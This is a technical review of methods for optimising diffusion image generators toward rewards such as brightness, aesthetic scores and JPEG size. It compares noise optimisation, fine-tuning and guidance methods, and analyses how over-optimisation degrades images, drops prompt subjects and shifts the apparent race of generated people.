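Each plain step provably raises the expected reward unless the gradient has vanished, provided that the step size ℓ is below 2/L, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The gradient can vanish in three ways: the reward is flat at the current image, changes in the noise no longer alter the image, or they alter it only in directions that don't affect the reward. The theorem concerns only the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the image itself gets better.

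Tang and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the reward's gradient from small random perturbations when the gradient is unavailable. In the formulas, x = M_θ(z) is the current image, ξ is a fresh Gaussian vector and δ is a small number.

**Zeroth-order estimation** treats the generator and the reward as one black box. It perturbs the noise, generates a new image each time, and averages the perturbations according to how much they changed the score:

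g(z) = average of [ r(M_θ(z + δξ)) − r(x) ] · ξ

**Hybrid-1** estimates only the reward's gradient, by perturbing the image itself:

h_1(x) = average of [ r(x + δξ) − r(x) ] · ξ

**Hybrid-2** perturbs the noise, generates a new image, and records how that image differs from the current one:

h_2(x) = average of [ r(M_θ(z + δξ)) − r(x) ] · [ M_θ(z + δξ) − x ]

Both hybrids replace ∂r/∂x_i in the chain rule with their estimate, h_i, and use the true gradient for the generator. In code, this means backpropagating from the sum of h_i · x_i with h_i held fixed. The reward can therefore be a black box, but the user needs the generator's weights and enough memory to differentiate through it.

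Tang and colleagues compared the methods on JPEG file size and the aesthetic score, giving each about the same computing time per step. This allowed 16 perturbations for zeroth-order estimation, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and finished highest on both rewards, despite having the fewest perturbations. Zeroth-order estimation was the slowest, and its scores fluctuated so much that Tang and colleagues plotted the best score so far instead of the current one.

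Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic score. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that the predictor works only on images, and an image with random noise added to its pixels is no longer a normal one. The predictor still returns a score, but the change in that score is a poor guide to how scores vary among realistic images. Hybrid-2 avoids this problem because it scores only images produced by the generator.

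Sampling error may also have contributed, because eight random directions cover almost none of a space with 786,432 pixel values. Even with a perfectly smooth reward, the cosine between Hybrid-1's estimate and the true gradient would typically be about 0.003. Hybrid-2's perturbations are differences between plausible images, which vary in far fewer ways. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but sampling error can't be the only cause, because it also affects Hybrid-1 on file size, where Tang and colleagues report no comparable failure.

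Tang and colleagues also state that Hybrid-2's estimate is approximately a constant times the reward's true gradient. This doesn't hold in general. Write J for the table of slopes ∂x_i/∂z_j. For small δ, the perturbed image differs from x by about δJξ, and averaging gives

h_2(x) ≈ δ² J Jᵀ ∇r(x)

which is a multiple of ∇r only if the generator responds equally strongly in every direction. Take a two-pixel image with x_1 = 2z_1 and x_2 = 0.5z_2, and brightness as the reward. The true gradient treats the two pixels equally, but h_2 favours the first by 16 to 1. After the chain rule, the update to the noise favours z_1 by 64 to 1, where the exact gradient would favour it by 4 to 1.

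For small δ, the resulting update still points in a direction that increases the reward, so the method works. The update concentrates on changes that the generator makes easily, which might help explain the method's speed, although Adam's adaptive steps would partly undo this effect.

### MIRA-DPO learns from comparisons

An optimiser can also ignore the size of the reward and use only the order of two images. MIRA-DPO, Zhai and colleagues' method for black-box rewards, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. It keeps two noise vectors for the same prompt and repeats the following steps:

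1. Generate an image from each vector.
2. Score both images, and call the higher-scoring one the winner and the other the loser.
3. Compute a loss that falls as the winner's vector becomes more favoured relative to its starting point and the loser's vector less so.
4. Move both vectors to reduce the loss.

After the last round it returns the winner's vector. The loss is

loss = −log S( β (D_w − D_l) ), with S(u) = 1 / (1 + e^{−u})

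For each image, D compares the current noise z with the starting noise z_0:

D = Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t | z_0, c)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z, c)‖² )

Here s is the gradient of the log-probability of the array x_t, which the diffusion network can estimate. Zhai and colleagues start with a generator that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. For the ideal solution, the reward equals β · log(p/p_0) plus a constant, where p and p_0 are the new and old probabilities of the path. The constant cancels when the loser's reward is subtracted from the winner's. The log-ratio is intractable, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with D.

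The reward affects this update only by determining which vector is the winner. It doesn't appear in the loss, so the winning margin makes no difference. Given the same two images and the same winner, the vectors would move in the same way whether the reward was file size, brightness or an aesthetic score. Over 50 rounds, the reward contributes at most 50 binary results to the optimisation.

DPO normally makes up for such sparse information by training one model on many pairs, but here the comparisons involve only two noise vectors. Zhai and colleagues test the method on JPEG compressibility, and file sizes fell. They don't report a control in which the winner is picked at random, which would show how much of the change came from the reward and how much from the loss itself.

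In the version of MIRA for differentiable rewards, D is a penalty that the optimiser keeps small. In MIRA-DPO, the loss instead pushes D up for the winner, and the main restraint is that S flattens out as the gap between winner and loser grows.

### Demon steers the image while it forms

Yeh and colleagues' method, Demon, intervenes at every denoising step and needs neither the reward's gradient nor the generator's. It takes its name from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in physics that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. At each step it

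1. draws K random noise vectors z^(1), …, z^(K);
2. takes a trial step with each of them;
3. finishes each trial image quickly with a noiseless sampler and scores the result, R_k;
4. combines the K vectors into one, giving more weight to those with higher scores;
5. takes the real step with the combined vector.

With d entries in each vector, the combination is

z* = √d · (Σ_k b_k z^(k)) / ‖Σ_k b_k z^(k)‖

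The factor √d restores the length that a Gaussian vector of this dimension almost always has. Without it, averaging would give the sampler unusually weak noise.

Yeh and colleagues propose two formulas for the weights b_k. The Boltzmann version sets b_k proportional to exp(R_k/τ), so all the weights are positive. As τ approaches zero, it picks the best vector. The tanh version uses b_k = tanh((R_k − mean)/τ), with τ normally set to the standard deviation of the K scores. For scores of 0.38, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.64, it gives weights of about −0.87, −0.39, 0.39 and 0.87. A negative weight reverses a vector, which makes bad vectors informative too. If a nudge in one direction lowered the score, the opposite nudge will probably raise it. The tanh version did better in most of the experiments.

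The method relies on the quick preview in the third step. Yeh and colleagues prove that tanh weights improve the reward if the preview's score equals the average score of the images that could still develop from that point, and if the sampler's numerical errors are negligible. They also measured the difference between the preview's score and that average, and found that the standard deviation of this error was about 0.08 late in the process, when little noise was left, and 0.40 early on. The preview is therefore least reliable when the main features of the image are still undecided.

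With K vectors per step and T denoising steps, Demon needs K × T reward evaluations for one image. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, 16 vectors and 16 steps gave a mean aesthetic score of 6.72 in five minutes, while 64 vectors and 64 steps gave 8.57 in 79 minutes. The smaller setting used 256 evaluations and still beat random sampling, for which Yeh and colleagues report a score of 6.5 after more than 800. Demon builds each step on the improvements from earlier ones, whereas best-of-N can only reject finished images. Using a consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy array to a finished image in one step, for faster previews gave 7.27 in five minutes.

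Because Demon needs only scores, almost anything can supply them. Yeh and colleagues connected it to two commercial vision-language models, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model a role, such as a journalist looking for an eye-catching picture, and had it choose between previews. A chosen preview scored 0.5 and a rejected one −0.5. PickScore, which was not used for steering, rated 14 of the 16 resulting images above those from the ordinary noiseless sampler. In another trial, one of the researchers acted as the reward function, choosing from 16 previews at each step the one closest to a photograph of a cat.

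## What happens when the reward is brightness or darkness?

Optimising brightness pushes an image towards pure white, and optimising darkness pushes it towards pure black. Along the way, the subject may change colour or disappear. In experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5, noise optimisation came close to both extremes. A fine-tuning method that never used the reward's gradient also came close to pure black.

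### Why researchers use such simple rewards

Hardly anyone wants a blank picture, but rewards for brightness or darkness are useful tests because the highest-scoring image is known in advance, unlike with an aesthetic score. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the extremes for a greyscale image with pixel values from −k to k. The average is −k if the image is entirely black and k if it is entirely white. Brightness is also calculated without a trained network, so a failure can't come from a network's scoring errors.

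Experimenters can also choose a prompt that contradicts the reward. If the prompt asks for a black duck and the reward is brightness, anyone can spot the failure from the colour of the duck. The conflict sets in gradually, however. Suppose pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a black animal covers a fraction f of an otherwise white image. Then

brightness = (1 − f) · 1 + f · (−1) = 1 − 2f

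An image in which a black duck fills a fifth of the frame can therefore reach a brightness of up to 0.6 through changes to the background alone. For the image to score higher, the duck has to shrink or turn paler.

The rewards also have some practical use because, according to Tang and colleagues, people often want very dark or very bright backgrounds, which the base models can't produce from prompting alone. The usual explanation is the noise used in training. Thousands of independent random numbers average out to almost zero, so even a very noisy training picture still reveals whether the original was light or dark, and the network learns to use this clue. The starting noise for a new image also averages almost zero, which to the network indicates medium brightness. Offset noise, a fine-tuning technique, makes the clue unreliable by shifting all the noise in a training picture up or down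 together. Noise optimisation needs no such fine-tuning, possibly because it can shift the average of the noise directly.

Learned rewards can also favour light or dark images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), reports that the preference predictor HPSv2 tends to favour bright lighting and vivid colours, while PickScore tends to favour dim lighting and muted colours. A developer who optimises either one may therefore change the brightness of the images without intending to.

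### How the animals change

Tang and colleagues paired the brightness reward with prompts of the form "black [animal]" and the darkness reward with "white [animal]", choosing the animals at random from a list. They repeated each experiment with 1,000 random seeds. They used both the CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model to check whether the images still fitted the prompts.

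The black duck turned white gradually. After about 20 of the 50 steps it looked more like a blue duck, and by then the researchers' estimate of how plausible the noise was had fallen almost to zero. On average over many runs, the CLIP score and the matching score both fell as the reward rose, which shows that the duck was not just the result of an unlucky seed. Tang and colleagues present these averages only as curves, so it is difficult to say how large the drops were.

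They also compared images with almost the same reward, some made with a penalty on implausible noise and some without. For "black rabbit" and "white chicken", the images made without the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour. This fits the formula above, because the optimiser can reach a moderate brightness by lightening either the background or the rabbit. However, the evidence is limited to a few selected pairs.

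When Zhai and colleagues used noise optimisation (DNO) to maximise darkness, it produced almost completely black images in which the white cat from the prompt was missing. This failure was more severe than that of the white duck, which had the wrong colour but was still a duck. With "black [animal]" prompts and the brightness reward, DNO produced excessively white, unrealistic images after 50 steps.

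Zhai and colleagues ran DNO with the noise penalty switched on, so these results are harder to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that the penalty kept images much closer to the prompt. The two set-ups differed in some respects, such as Zhai and colleagues' use of 100 denoising steps per image instead of 50. Zhai and colleagues also don't report how strong they made the penalty.

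They also measured CLIP scores while optimising for darkness, averaging over five seeds. Stopping earlier would have given higher CLIP scores but less darkness, so their images, too, moved away from the prompt as the reward rose.

### The reward values

Zhai and colleagues report mean rewards for 45 animal prompts, such as "generate an image of a cat". These prompts don't name a colour, so a model rewarded for brightness can draw a white cat, or one rewarded for darkness a black cat, and still follow the prompt. The means therefore measure how far each method raised the reward, but not how often its images failed to match the prompt.

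The comparison covers the paper's own method, MIRA, along with DNO, DDPO, best-of-50, Diffusion-DPO, D3PO, DyMO and InitNO. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO fine-tune the model on pairs of preferred and rejected images. DyMO steers the denoising process towards several goals at once. InitNO searches for starting noise that makes the image follow the prompt more closely, so it doesn't optimise brightness or darkness.

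The table also shows each value on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), assuming the original scale runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Brightness reward | Average pixel, 0–255 | Darkness reward | Average pixel, 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.123 | 112 | 0.087 | 116 |
| InitNO | −0.041 | 122 | 0.113 | 113 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.105 | 141 | 0.353 | 82 |
| DyMO | 0.320 | 168 | 0.008 | 126 |
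| Diffusion-DPO | 0.485 | 189 | 0.159 | 107 |
| DDPO | 0.570 | 200 | 0.782 | 28 |
| D3PO | 0.715 | 219 | 0.982 | 2 |
| MIRA | 0.805 | 230 | 0.894 | 14 |
| DNO | 0.945 | 248 | 1.044 | −6 |

Zhai and colleagues don't state the pixel scale. It can't be 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, because the base model's brightness is negative. Stable Diffusion usually uses −1 to 1, which fits nearly all the values. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) instead defines brightness as luminance from 0 to 1. Luminance normally gives green more weight than red or blue, so even after rescaling, its values would not be strictly comparable with those in the table.

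DNO's darkness value of 1.044 is impossible if every pixel lies between −1 and 1, because the average can't fall below −1 and so darkness can't exceed 1. Zhai and colleagues don't explain this value, but they probably computed the reward before clipping the pixel values. Stable Diffusion's decoder, the network that produces the final pixels, has no hard limit on its output, and the software normally clips the values to the valid range afterwards. There is good reason to use the unclipped values in gradient-based optimisation, because clipping would remove the gradient at every pixel that is already black.

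If this explanation is correct, the blank black image is not quite the maximum the test was supposed to have. The optimiser could keep increasing the reward by pushing black pixels further below −1. The image would look the same on any screen, but this would still be a hack under the wider definition of reward hacking.

Differences below about 0.1 in the table may not mean much. If darkness is the negative of brightness, as Tang and colleagues define it, the same base images would score −0.123 for brightness and 0.123 for darkness. The reported darkness is 0.087, a gap of 0.036, so the two values probably come from different images. For InitNO, which ignores both rewards, the corresponding gap is 0.072. DyMO's images optimised for darkness were lighter than the base model's, but only by 0.079.

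### How unusual are these images?

The best-of-N results make it possible to estimate how much brightness normally varies between images for the same prompt. The estimate below is this report's own and assumes that brightness follows a bell curve. The best of N draws then lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean, so dividing the gain from best-of-N by that number gives the standard deviation:

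standard deviation ≈ (mean reward of best-of-N − mean reward of base model) / e_N

where e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| N | e_N | Gain in brightness | Implied standard deviation | Gain in darkness | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.242 | 0.118 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.252 | 0.117 |
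| 50 | 2.25 | 0.228 | 0.101 | 0.266 | 0.118 |

The darkness results fit the bell curve very well. For brightness, the value for N = 30 is an outlier, but the other two agree. A standard deviation of about 0.1 seems reasonable for both rewards.

DNO raised brightness by 1.068, from −0.123 to 0.945, which makes its images between ten and eleven standard deviations brighter than the base model's average. When the reward is darkness, its images are about eight standard deviations darker than that average. DDPO's bright images are about seven standard deviations above the mean, and D3PO's are about eight.

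These distances are a poor guide to exact probabilities. The bell curve would put the chance of drawing an image as bright as DNO's average at about 1 in 3 × 10²⁵, but the best-of-N results test the curve only to a little over two standard deviations. Real images may include more extremes than the curve predicts, such as a white rabbit in snow. Even so, random sampling would be unlikely to match DNO's brightness with any realistic number of draws, since going from 40 draws to 50 raised the mean by only 0.011.

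MIRA's images are also far outside the base model's normal brightness range, with a mean of 0.805, about nine standard deviations above the base model's average. Zhai and colleagues designed the method to keep images close to what the base model would produce, and in their examples it does preserve the animals much better than DNO does. The extra brightness may be exactly what a user who asked for a brighter image wanted.

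### What happened without the gradient?

Neither DDPO nor D3PO used the gradient of brightness or darkness, yet both moved the rewards much further than best-of-50. Their values were lower than DNO's, but this doesn't show how much the gradient contributed, because the methods also differed in other ways. DDPO took 12 hours of training and D3PO took 24, and both then generated images from fresh random noise. DNO adjusted the noise separately for each image, which took about five minutes.

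Zhai and colleagues don't show any of the images that DDPO or D3PO produced for these rewards, and they report CLIP scores for the two methods only when optimising the aesthetic score. GPT-4o preferred DDPO's brightness-optimised images to the base model's in 80% of comparisons, but it was instructed to consider brightness as well as the prompt. The reward values are therefore the main evidence of what the images looked like.

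D3PO reached a mean darkness of 0.982 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to an average pixel value of about 2 out of 255. A white animal could cover at most 0.9% of such an image, by the earlier formula with black and white exchanged, or about 3% if unclipped background pixels averaged −1.044. A faint outline or a very small animal might survive, but most of the images must have been almost entirely black. Withholding the gradient evidently did not stop the optimisation from approaching the blank image.

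DDPO's values leave more room for an animal in the image. A darkness of 0.782 would allow a white animal covering about 11% of a black image, and a brightness of 0.570 would allow a black animal covering about 21% of a white one. These averages don't show whether DDPO produced well-composed animals against plain backgrounds or washed the animals out.

### SDXL and FLUX

Tang and colleagues also applied the brightness and darkness rewards to SDXL, a newer and larger model than Stable Diffusion v1.5, and found similar effects. They used more elaborate prompts, such as a 1970s baseball player or a beef steak, and kept the noise penalty on. They show example images but report no reward values or CLIP scores. The examples show that the method can change the lighting in SDXL's images, but not how often it makes them follow the prompt less closely.

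In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) report clearer failures with FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model. They left its weights unchanged and used the reward to guide the image at each generation step. A brightness reward that applied a mask to the image removed the welder the prompt had asked for. A reward for blueness produced flat blue images missing the artist or candles in the prompt. A subject can therefore disappear even when it is compatible with the reward, since welders, artists and candles can all appear in bright or blue images.

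Dandapanthula and Boffi trace reward hacking to the way guidance is usually calculated. Ideally, guidance would draw images from the distribution

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ r(x))

where p is the base model's distribution, r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. This requires considering all the images that could still develop from the current state, but most methods use only one or a few of them. For a Gaussian distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using a single possible image makes the results overshoot and become too similar to each other.

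Brightness is a special case that this proof doesn't cover. Because its gradient never changes, guidance based on a single possible image happens to be exact in the same Gaussian setting. If brightness has mean m and standard deviation s under the base model, both the ideal and the simplified calculation give a new distribution with

mean = m + λ s², standard deviation = s

The simplified calculation may still have contributed to the missing welder, because real images are not Gaussian and FLUX generates a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels. But excessive strength alone can produce nearly blank images. With Stable Diffusion v1.5's base mean of −0.123 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.1, λ = 107 would raise the mean brightness to about 0.95, roughly DNO's level, without any error in the guidance.

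## What happens when the reward is an aesthetic score?

Optimising an aesthetic score often improves an image at first, giving it richer colours and a more striking composition. As the score keeps climbing, photographs turn into paintings or cartoons, colours become oversaturated and fine detail disappears. Images for different prompts may start to look alike, and eventually the subject can vanish. No single experiment shows all of these stages, but fine-tuning and noise optimisation each show some of them. The evidence is better for some stages than others.

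### From photographs to drawings

Black and colleagues used DDPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.4 for an aesthetic score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The base model produced naturalistic animals, but the fine-tuned model produced artistic drawings. A drawing of an animal still matches the prompt, so this change is a hack only if the user wanted a photograph.

The cause is probably the ratings used to train the predictor. Black and colleagues note that the images people rated highest were mostly artwork. A predictor trained on these ratings associates the features of artwork with high scores. An optimiser can then raise the score by making a photograph look drawn, even if the result is a poor drawing.

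The aesthetic predictor may not be the only reason images become more artistic. When Black and colleagues instead rewarded images for matching their prompts, with no aesthetic score in the reward, nearly all the images still became more cartoon-like or artistic. The prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, and such scenes probably appear more often as illustrations than as photographs in the generator's training data.

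A later experiment makes the predictor a more plausible cause. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, optimised the noise given to FLUX to raise the images' aesthetic score. Without a penalty to keep the noise close to Gaussian, the images developed cartoon-like artefacts. The two experiments used different generators and optimisation methods, but both used an aesthetic predictor and the same simple animal prompts.

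DDPO's drawings look attractive partly because Black and colleagues took them from the last saved version of the model before it began to deteriorate, a point they judged by eye for each method. The published images therefore don't show the effects of further training.

Aesthetic scores also rose for subjects that were not in the training prompts, including 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. For the prompt "wolf", the mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. The reported standard errors imply that the base model's wolf scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average wolf from the tuned model scored roughly three standard deviations above the original average.

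Zhai and colleagues show more of the later stages in images from successive points in 50 rounds of noise optimisation on Stable Diffusion v1.5. With the noise-optimisation method DNO, the images drift towards oversaturated colours and lose detail. Their method, MIRA, makes the colours richer without the same damage, which supports the idea that some of the early change is a real improvement.

In the clearest example of a lost subject, DNO produced a high-scoring "fly" image with no fly in it. The aesthetic predictor's only input is the image, so it can't penalise the omission.

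### Do different prompts lead to the same image?

There is a simple reason to expect images for different prompts to become more alike. If α is the angle between CLIP's list of numbers for an image and the predictor's weights, w, the score is

r(x) = |w| cos α + b

The formula doesn't include the prompt, so when the optimiser reduces α to raise the score, it pushes images of cats and toasters towards the same w. Two images within an angle α of w are at most 2α apart. If α reached zero, CLIP would produce the same numbers for every image.

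This limit is loose until α becomes small, and the generator may be unable to produce an image that close to w. The prompt also influences the generator throughout the optimisation. The formula therefore shows which way the optimisation pushes the images, but not how similar they become.

There is less experimental evidence of convergence. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier reports of over-optimised models turning different starting noise into the same high-reward image. Those reports describe a loss of variety for a given prompt, and they are not specific to aesthetic scores. DDPO's drawings offer some evidence that an aesthetic reward causes convergence across prompts, because different animals took on an artistic style, but sharing a style is much weaker convergence than producing identical images.

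### Scores above the rating scale

Tang and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows their aesthetic scores and estimated times on a single A800 GPU. SPIN fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of human preferences. AlignProp fine-tunes it by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the generation process. The noise optimisation results come from DNO with a penalty on implausible noise.

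| Method | Time | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 |
| SPIN | About 20 hours of training | 6.25 |
| DDPO | About 56 hours of training | 7.18 |
| AlignProp | About 12 hours of training | 8.94 |
| Noise optimisation | 1 minute per image | 5.75 |
| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 |
| Noise optimisation | 5 minutes per image | 8.59 |
| Noise optimisation | 10 minutes per image | 10.68 |

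The last score is higher than any rating a person could have given, because the predictor's formula isn't capped at 10. Its maximum is |w| + b, which depends on the fitted weights rather than on the scale people used.

A score above 10 means that the predictor is extrapolating beyond the ratings it was trained on, so the score has no direct equivalent in human ratings. The image isn't necessarily ugly, but it is extremely unusual for the base model. A score of 10.68 is about 16 standard deviations above the base model's mean, using the standard deviation of 0.33 estimated earlier from best-of-N.

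The score was still rising when the test ended, though its gains had slowed from about 0.7 points per minute between the first and fifth minutes to about 0.4 between the fifth and tenth. There is no sign that the optimiser was about to stop at 10 or shortly after.

Using the aesthetic score's gradient doesn't always produce such large changes. Tang and colleagues also tested loss-guided diffusion, which adds a reward gradient to each denoising step. Its images scored 5.34 or 5.22, depending on the setting, slightly below the base model's. Black and colleagues tried universal guidance, a similar approach, on the wolf prompt and obtained 6.14, compared with 5.95 for the base model.

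Tang and colleagues' table also lists HPS and PickScore, and both rise steeply under noise optimisation. These figures seem to come from separate runs, each optimised for one score, so they aren't evidence that the images with an aesthetic score of 10.68 also did well on the other two measures.

### High scores and weak matches to the prompt

Zhai and colleagues ran DNO for about five minutes per image and reached a mean aesthetic score of 9.04. Tang and colleagues report a similar score of 8.59 after five minutes, using half as many denoising steps.

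DNO's score rises as steps are added. Zhai and colleagues consider this a hallmark of reward hacking, since their own method's score stays nearly flat. But each extra step also gives DNO another noise vector to adjust, and that added freedom should raise the score whether or not the images get worse. The rise alone is therefore ambiguous evidence of reward hacking.

DNO also had the lowest CLIP score of the eight methods compared. The CLIP scores below appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5 in the original definition.

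| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 |
| DyMO | 5.72 | 25.40 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.34 |
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.90 |
| InitNO | 5.26 or 5.72 | 24.56 |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 or 6.04 | 24.07 |
| D3PO | 6.03 | 23.30 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 |

Zhai and colleagues' tables give different aesthetic scores for two methods. Best-of-50 scores 6.111 in the table of rewards but 6.044 in the table of CLIP scores, and InitNO scores 5.259 in the first but 5.720 in the second. Both discrepancies are probably copying errors, since in the first table 6.044 is the score for best-of-30 and 5.720 is the score for DyMO. Neither affects the comparison with DNO.

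The CLIP scores rank the methods, but they don't make clear how much of the match to the prompt each one lost, because Zhai and colleagues give no CLIP score for unselected images from the base model. Best-of-50 only selects from the base model's ordinary images, yet its CLIP score is closer to DNO's than to MIRA's. D3PO's CLIP score is almost as low as DNO's, although its aesthetic score is three points lower.

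The aesthetic predictor and at least some of Zhai and colleagues' CLIP scores use the same version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Optimising the aesthetic score turns CLIP's numbers for the image towards w, which can turn them away from its numbers for the prompt. Some of the decline in CLIP score could therefore occur even if the animal remains easy for a person to recognise.

Human judgements provide stronger evidence of reward hacking. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of images optimised for the aesthetic score and asked which they would prefer to receive, given the prompt. MIRA's images had a win rate of 80.3% against DNO's, counting ties as half a win, even though DNO's mean aesthetic score was 3.4 points higher.

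That study didn't compare DNO's images with the base model's, but GPT-4o did, and it chose DNO's in 42% of comparisons even though they scored 3.7 points higher on average. With only 45 prompts, the true rate could be 50%. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid overly vibrant colours and stylised shapes, which counts against some of the changes an aesthetic score encourages. The comparison gives no evidence that the extra 3.7 points made the images better, but it doesn't firmly establish that they became worse.

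### Why does DDPO's score vary so much?

DDPO scored 7.18 in Tang and colleagues' comparison but only 5.62 in Zhai and colleagues'. Training time is the most obvious explanation, since the first score followed an estimated 56 hours of training and the second followed 12. If the score had risen at a steady rate during the 56-hour run, it would have reached about 5.76 after 12 hours. That would account for roughly nine tenths of the difference, although training doesn't usually progress so evenly.

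Other differences may also matter. Zhai and colleagues used prompts of the form "generate an image of a cat", whereas Black and colleagues' original prompts were simpler, and a model tuned on one wording may improve less on another. The original DDPO experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, while both later comparisons used v1.5. The bug in the original aesthetic reward and the uncertainty about predictor versions also make comparisons harder.

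Both later papers report a score of 5.367 for the base model, which suggests that they used similar prompts and the same predictor, and makes training time a more likely explanation. The match would be weaker evidence if the more recent one had reused the other's figure.

Black and colleagues' scores for "wolf" are a poor basis for comparing DDPO with other methods, because they cover a single animal and the base model already scored 5.95, well above the average of 5.37 in the later comparisons. DDPO's aesthetic scores can therefore be compared with those of other methods only after checking the training time, prompts and predictor behind each score.

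### Do other quality scores improve as well?

One way to check an optimised image is to score it with a held-out measure, which played no part in the optimisation. When Tang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 without the noise penalty, the held-out measures HPS and PickScore fell. With the penalty, neither fell, and the aesthetic score rose about as fast as without it. The noise became implausible much more slowly than with the brightness reward.

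Hwang and colleagues found a similar decline when they ran FLUX, a newer model, as a one-step generator. They optimised the noise for 500 rounds and measured HPSv2 and ImageReward, another predictor of human preference, every 100 rounds. Without a penalty, both held-out scores fell steadily while the aesthetic score rose. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

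Hwang and colleagues also show that a higher aesthetic score doesn't have to come with lower held-out scores. They designed a penalty that makes the noise resemble ordinary Gaussian noise by matching the average and spread of the individual values and removing regular patterns, such as a checkerboard, that a simple check of the values would miss. After the same number of rounds, both the aesthetic score and the held-out scores were higher with this penalty than without one. Part of the harm in the unpenalised run therefore seems to come from the unusual noise, not just from optimising the aesthetic score.

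These measures don't replace human judgement. Zhai and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' noise penalty and still found oversaturated images that people disliked. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with vivid colours, so an HPS score may also stay stable when an image has become too colourful.

### Does the predictor also favour certain people?

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how an aesthetic score affects images of people, which animal prompts can't show. They used noise optimisation on three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α). They compared the aesthetic score with several other rewards and with a control called incompression, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image. The control has no training data, so it can't have learned a preference for any group.

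For the test of race, they first searched for noise that produced people of different races and genders in 15 occupations. They then removed race and gender from the prompt, leaving descriptions such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", and optimised the noise for 100 rounds. Before and after optimisation, a classifier based on CLIP assigned each person to one of four racial groups by comparing the image with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

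The table summarises the results for 1,800 starting images. The second column gives the average for people initially classified as Asian, Black or Latino. The final column applies the reported percentages to the number of images in each group, so its values are approximate. The classifier initially labelled 62% of the images as White.

| Reward | Non-White images that became White | White images that stayed White | White share afterwards |
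|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 99% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 97% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36% | 87% | 67% |
| Incompression (control) | 20% | 90% | 61% |
| PickScore | 21% | 78% | 54% |
| Aesthetic score | 20% | 64% | 44% |

The strong shift towards White people that Abdel Magid and colleagues emphasise comes from HPS and ImageReward. The aesthetic score changed non-White people to White about as often as the control did, but it changed White people to other races much more often. Of the people initially classified as White, 18% were afterwards classified as Asian and 14% as Black, compared with 5% and 2% for the control.

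Minimising the aesthetic score had the reverse effect. The classifier relabelled 31% of Black people as White, compared with 6% when the score was maximised and 8% when the control was minimised. This reversal makes it less likely that the shift is random.

This may not reflect how the predictor would rate ordinary photographs of people from different groups. The classifier uses CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network that supplies the predictor's input. Changing an image to increase its aesthetic score could therefore change the classifier's label, even if the person's appearance changes less than the new label implies. Human labels, or a classifier based on a different network, would help to show how much the appearance had changed.

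Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured how often optimisation led a classifier to flag images as unsuitable for work, usually because of nudity or sexualised content. PickScore caused the largest increase, averaging 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. On SD-Turbo, the aesthetic score also caused a larger increase for women than for men. The prompts described people in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike, so a user would not reasonably expect the added sexual content.

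These tests cover noise optimisation on one-step generators with the noise penalty switched on. Fine-tuning could produce different effects, which would reach every later user of the model. A developer who tested the aesthetic score only on animals could not notice them.

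## What happens with file size, captioning models and object detectors?

Rewarding small JPEG files removes backgrounds and smooths the subject, while rewarding large ones adds noise and sharp edges. Rewards based on captioning models, text readers or object detectors can make images match their prompts better, but diffusion models can also exploit them. One model learned to write a number above a group of animals instead of drawing that many. Others filled more and more of the image with the text they had to render. Most of these rewards also do little to discourage distorted objects.

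### Shrinking and enlarging a JPEG file

Black and colleagues chose file size as a reward partly because prompts can't control it. Captions on the web rarely mention file size, so a model can't learn what such a request means. All their images were 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how well an image compressed. The prompts named 398 kinds of animal.

When the reward favoured small files, DDPO removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When it favoured large files, DDPO added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, meaning rapid variation from one pixel to the next. Both results make sense given how JPEG works. It divides the lightness channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, 4,096 of them in an image of this size, and represents each block as a combination of 64 wave patterns. If a block has only one shade, rounding leaves at most one of these patterns. A noisy block keeps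 many more, and each one takes up space in the file.

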